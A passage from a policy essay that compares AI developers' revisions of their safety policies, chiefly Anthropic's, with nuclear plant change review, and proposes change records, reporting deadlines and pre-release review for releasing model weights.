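| 30 days | About a quarter | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7 times |
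| 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 24 months | 6 | 64 times |

A company could weaken a safeguard when its models could complete one-hour tasks and not report the change until they could complete 64-hour tasks. Task length is an imperfect guide to danger, and the trend may slow. But a reactor changes so little in two years that an inspector can usually still assess an old decision under the original conditions, while an AI developer may have replaced every model the decision applied to.

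Shorter reporting intervals help, but even Anthropic's Risk Reports can disclose a decision after a delay longer than the interval between reports. Since version 3.4, a report need only cover the company's models and activities up to 30 days before publication. A decision made the day after that cutoff may not appear until the next report, almost seven months later if Anthropic uses the full six-month interval. The company publishes separate updates for models that pose significantly greater risks, but these may not cover a changed exception or interpretation.

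A better deadline would be the developer's next use of the change. The developer would complete the record before it relied on the new text to train or release a model, and would send the summary entry to the state the same day. Less urgent entries could go in with the risk summaries that SB 53 already requires every three months. Developers can reasonably object that rapid reporting leaves less time for careful analysis, and Anthropic moved from three-month to six-month evaluations because its teams were rushing. But a change record takes much less work than an evaluation, since the company should already know what it changed and why.

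### Models that nobody can recall

Correcting a policy after a release may have no effect on the model. If a developer has published the model's weights (the files that let others run it), or someone has stolen them, the developer cannot retrieve the copies. Like the fuel in Holtec's loaded canisters, the copies stay where they are, whatever the reviewer later decides about the change.

A company that runs its models only on servers it controls can withdraw a model, restrict access or restore a safeguard within hours, which is far easier than replacing a steam generator. The regulator could therefore order a useful correction after the fact, but it could not undo a cyberattack or take back dangerous instructions that a user had already received.

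After-the-fact review is therefore a poor fit when a revision weakens safety rules that affect the release of model weights. A short outside review before release would be justified in those cases, even if the developer could still approve all its other changes itself. For hosted models, a complete record on the day of the change and a power to order the developer to restore the earlier rules quickly may be enough for most revisions. Severe, fast-acting harms would still be an exception, because even a few hours could be too long.

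### Reviewing a policy that no authority approved

An NRC inspector can compare a changed plant with a safety analysis report that the agency has examined. No authority approved Anthropic's first policy or any later version, so an auditor comparing version 3.0 with version 2.2 can only check one company document against another. The auditor can judge whether Anthropic described the change candidly and acted consistently, but has no accepted standard for deciding whether either version was strict enough.

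The comparison can even favour a company with a worse policy. Anthropic drew criticism for withdrawing an ambitious promise. A competitor that never promised to pause would have a clean record because it had no such promise to weaken.

A partial answer is to treat the first version filed under a law as the baseline and to publish all developers' main commitments side by side. Readers could then see where each company started and how it had changed. This still would not establish that any policy was adequate. Anthropic recommends in version 3.0 that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, probably through national regulation. Until someone has that authority, an audit report should state that it covers only candour and consistency, so that a company cannot present it as approval of its safety policy.

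### The case for easy revision

Karnofsky argues that people should judge a revision on its merits without assuming that any loosening is dishonourable. He wanted it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". He also writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to treat it as permanently binding.

His examples from inside Anthropic support the view that safety policies need room to improve. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, and he worried that the company had neglected ordinary security measures as a result. Staff disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by skilled insiders. He also warned that people may satisfy the wording of a requirement they consider unreasonable while ignoring its purpose. If a regulator had frozen the policy, these problems would have remained.

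With the change record, a developer could still correct such mistakes on the day it found them. It would have to write down the old rule, the new rule and the reason, which Anthropic already did reasonably well for most of its updates after version 3.0. If each record took two days of staff time, a company that changed 20 commitments in a year would spend only 40 working days on them.

The harder objection is that a public label such as "weakening" could discourage companies from revising their policies. Some of that pressure is useful, because it gives a board a reason to ask whether the change is needed. For fairness, a developer should be able to attach its defence to the entry, and the summary should report improvements as prominently as weakenings. Anthropic's entry for April 2026, for example, would record that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power to request outside reviews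 and approve the choice of reviewers.
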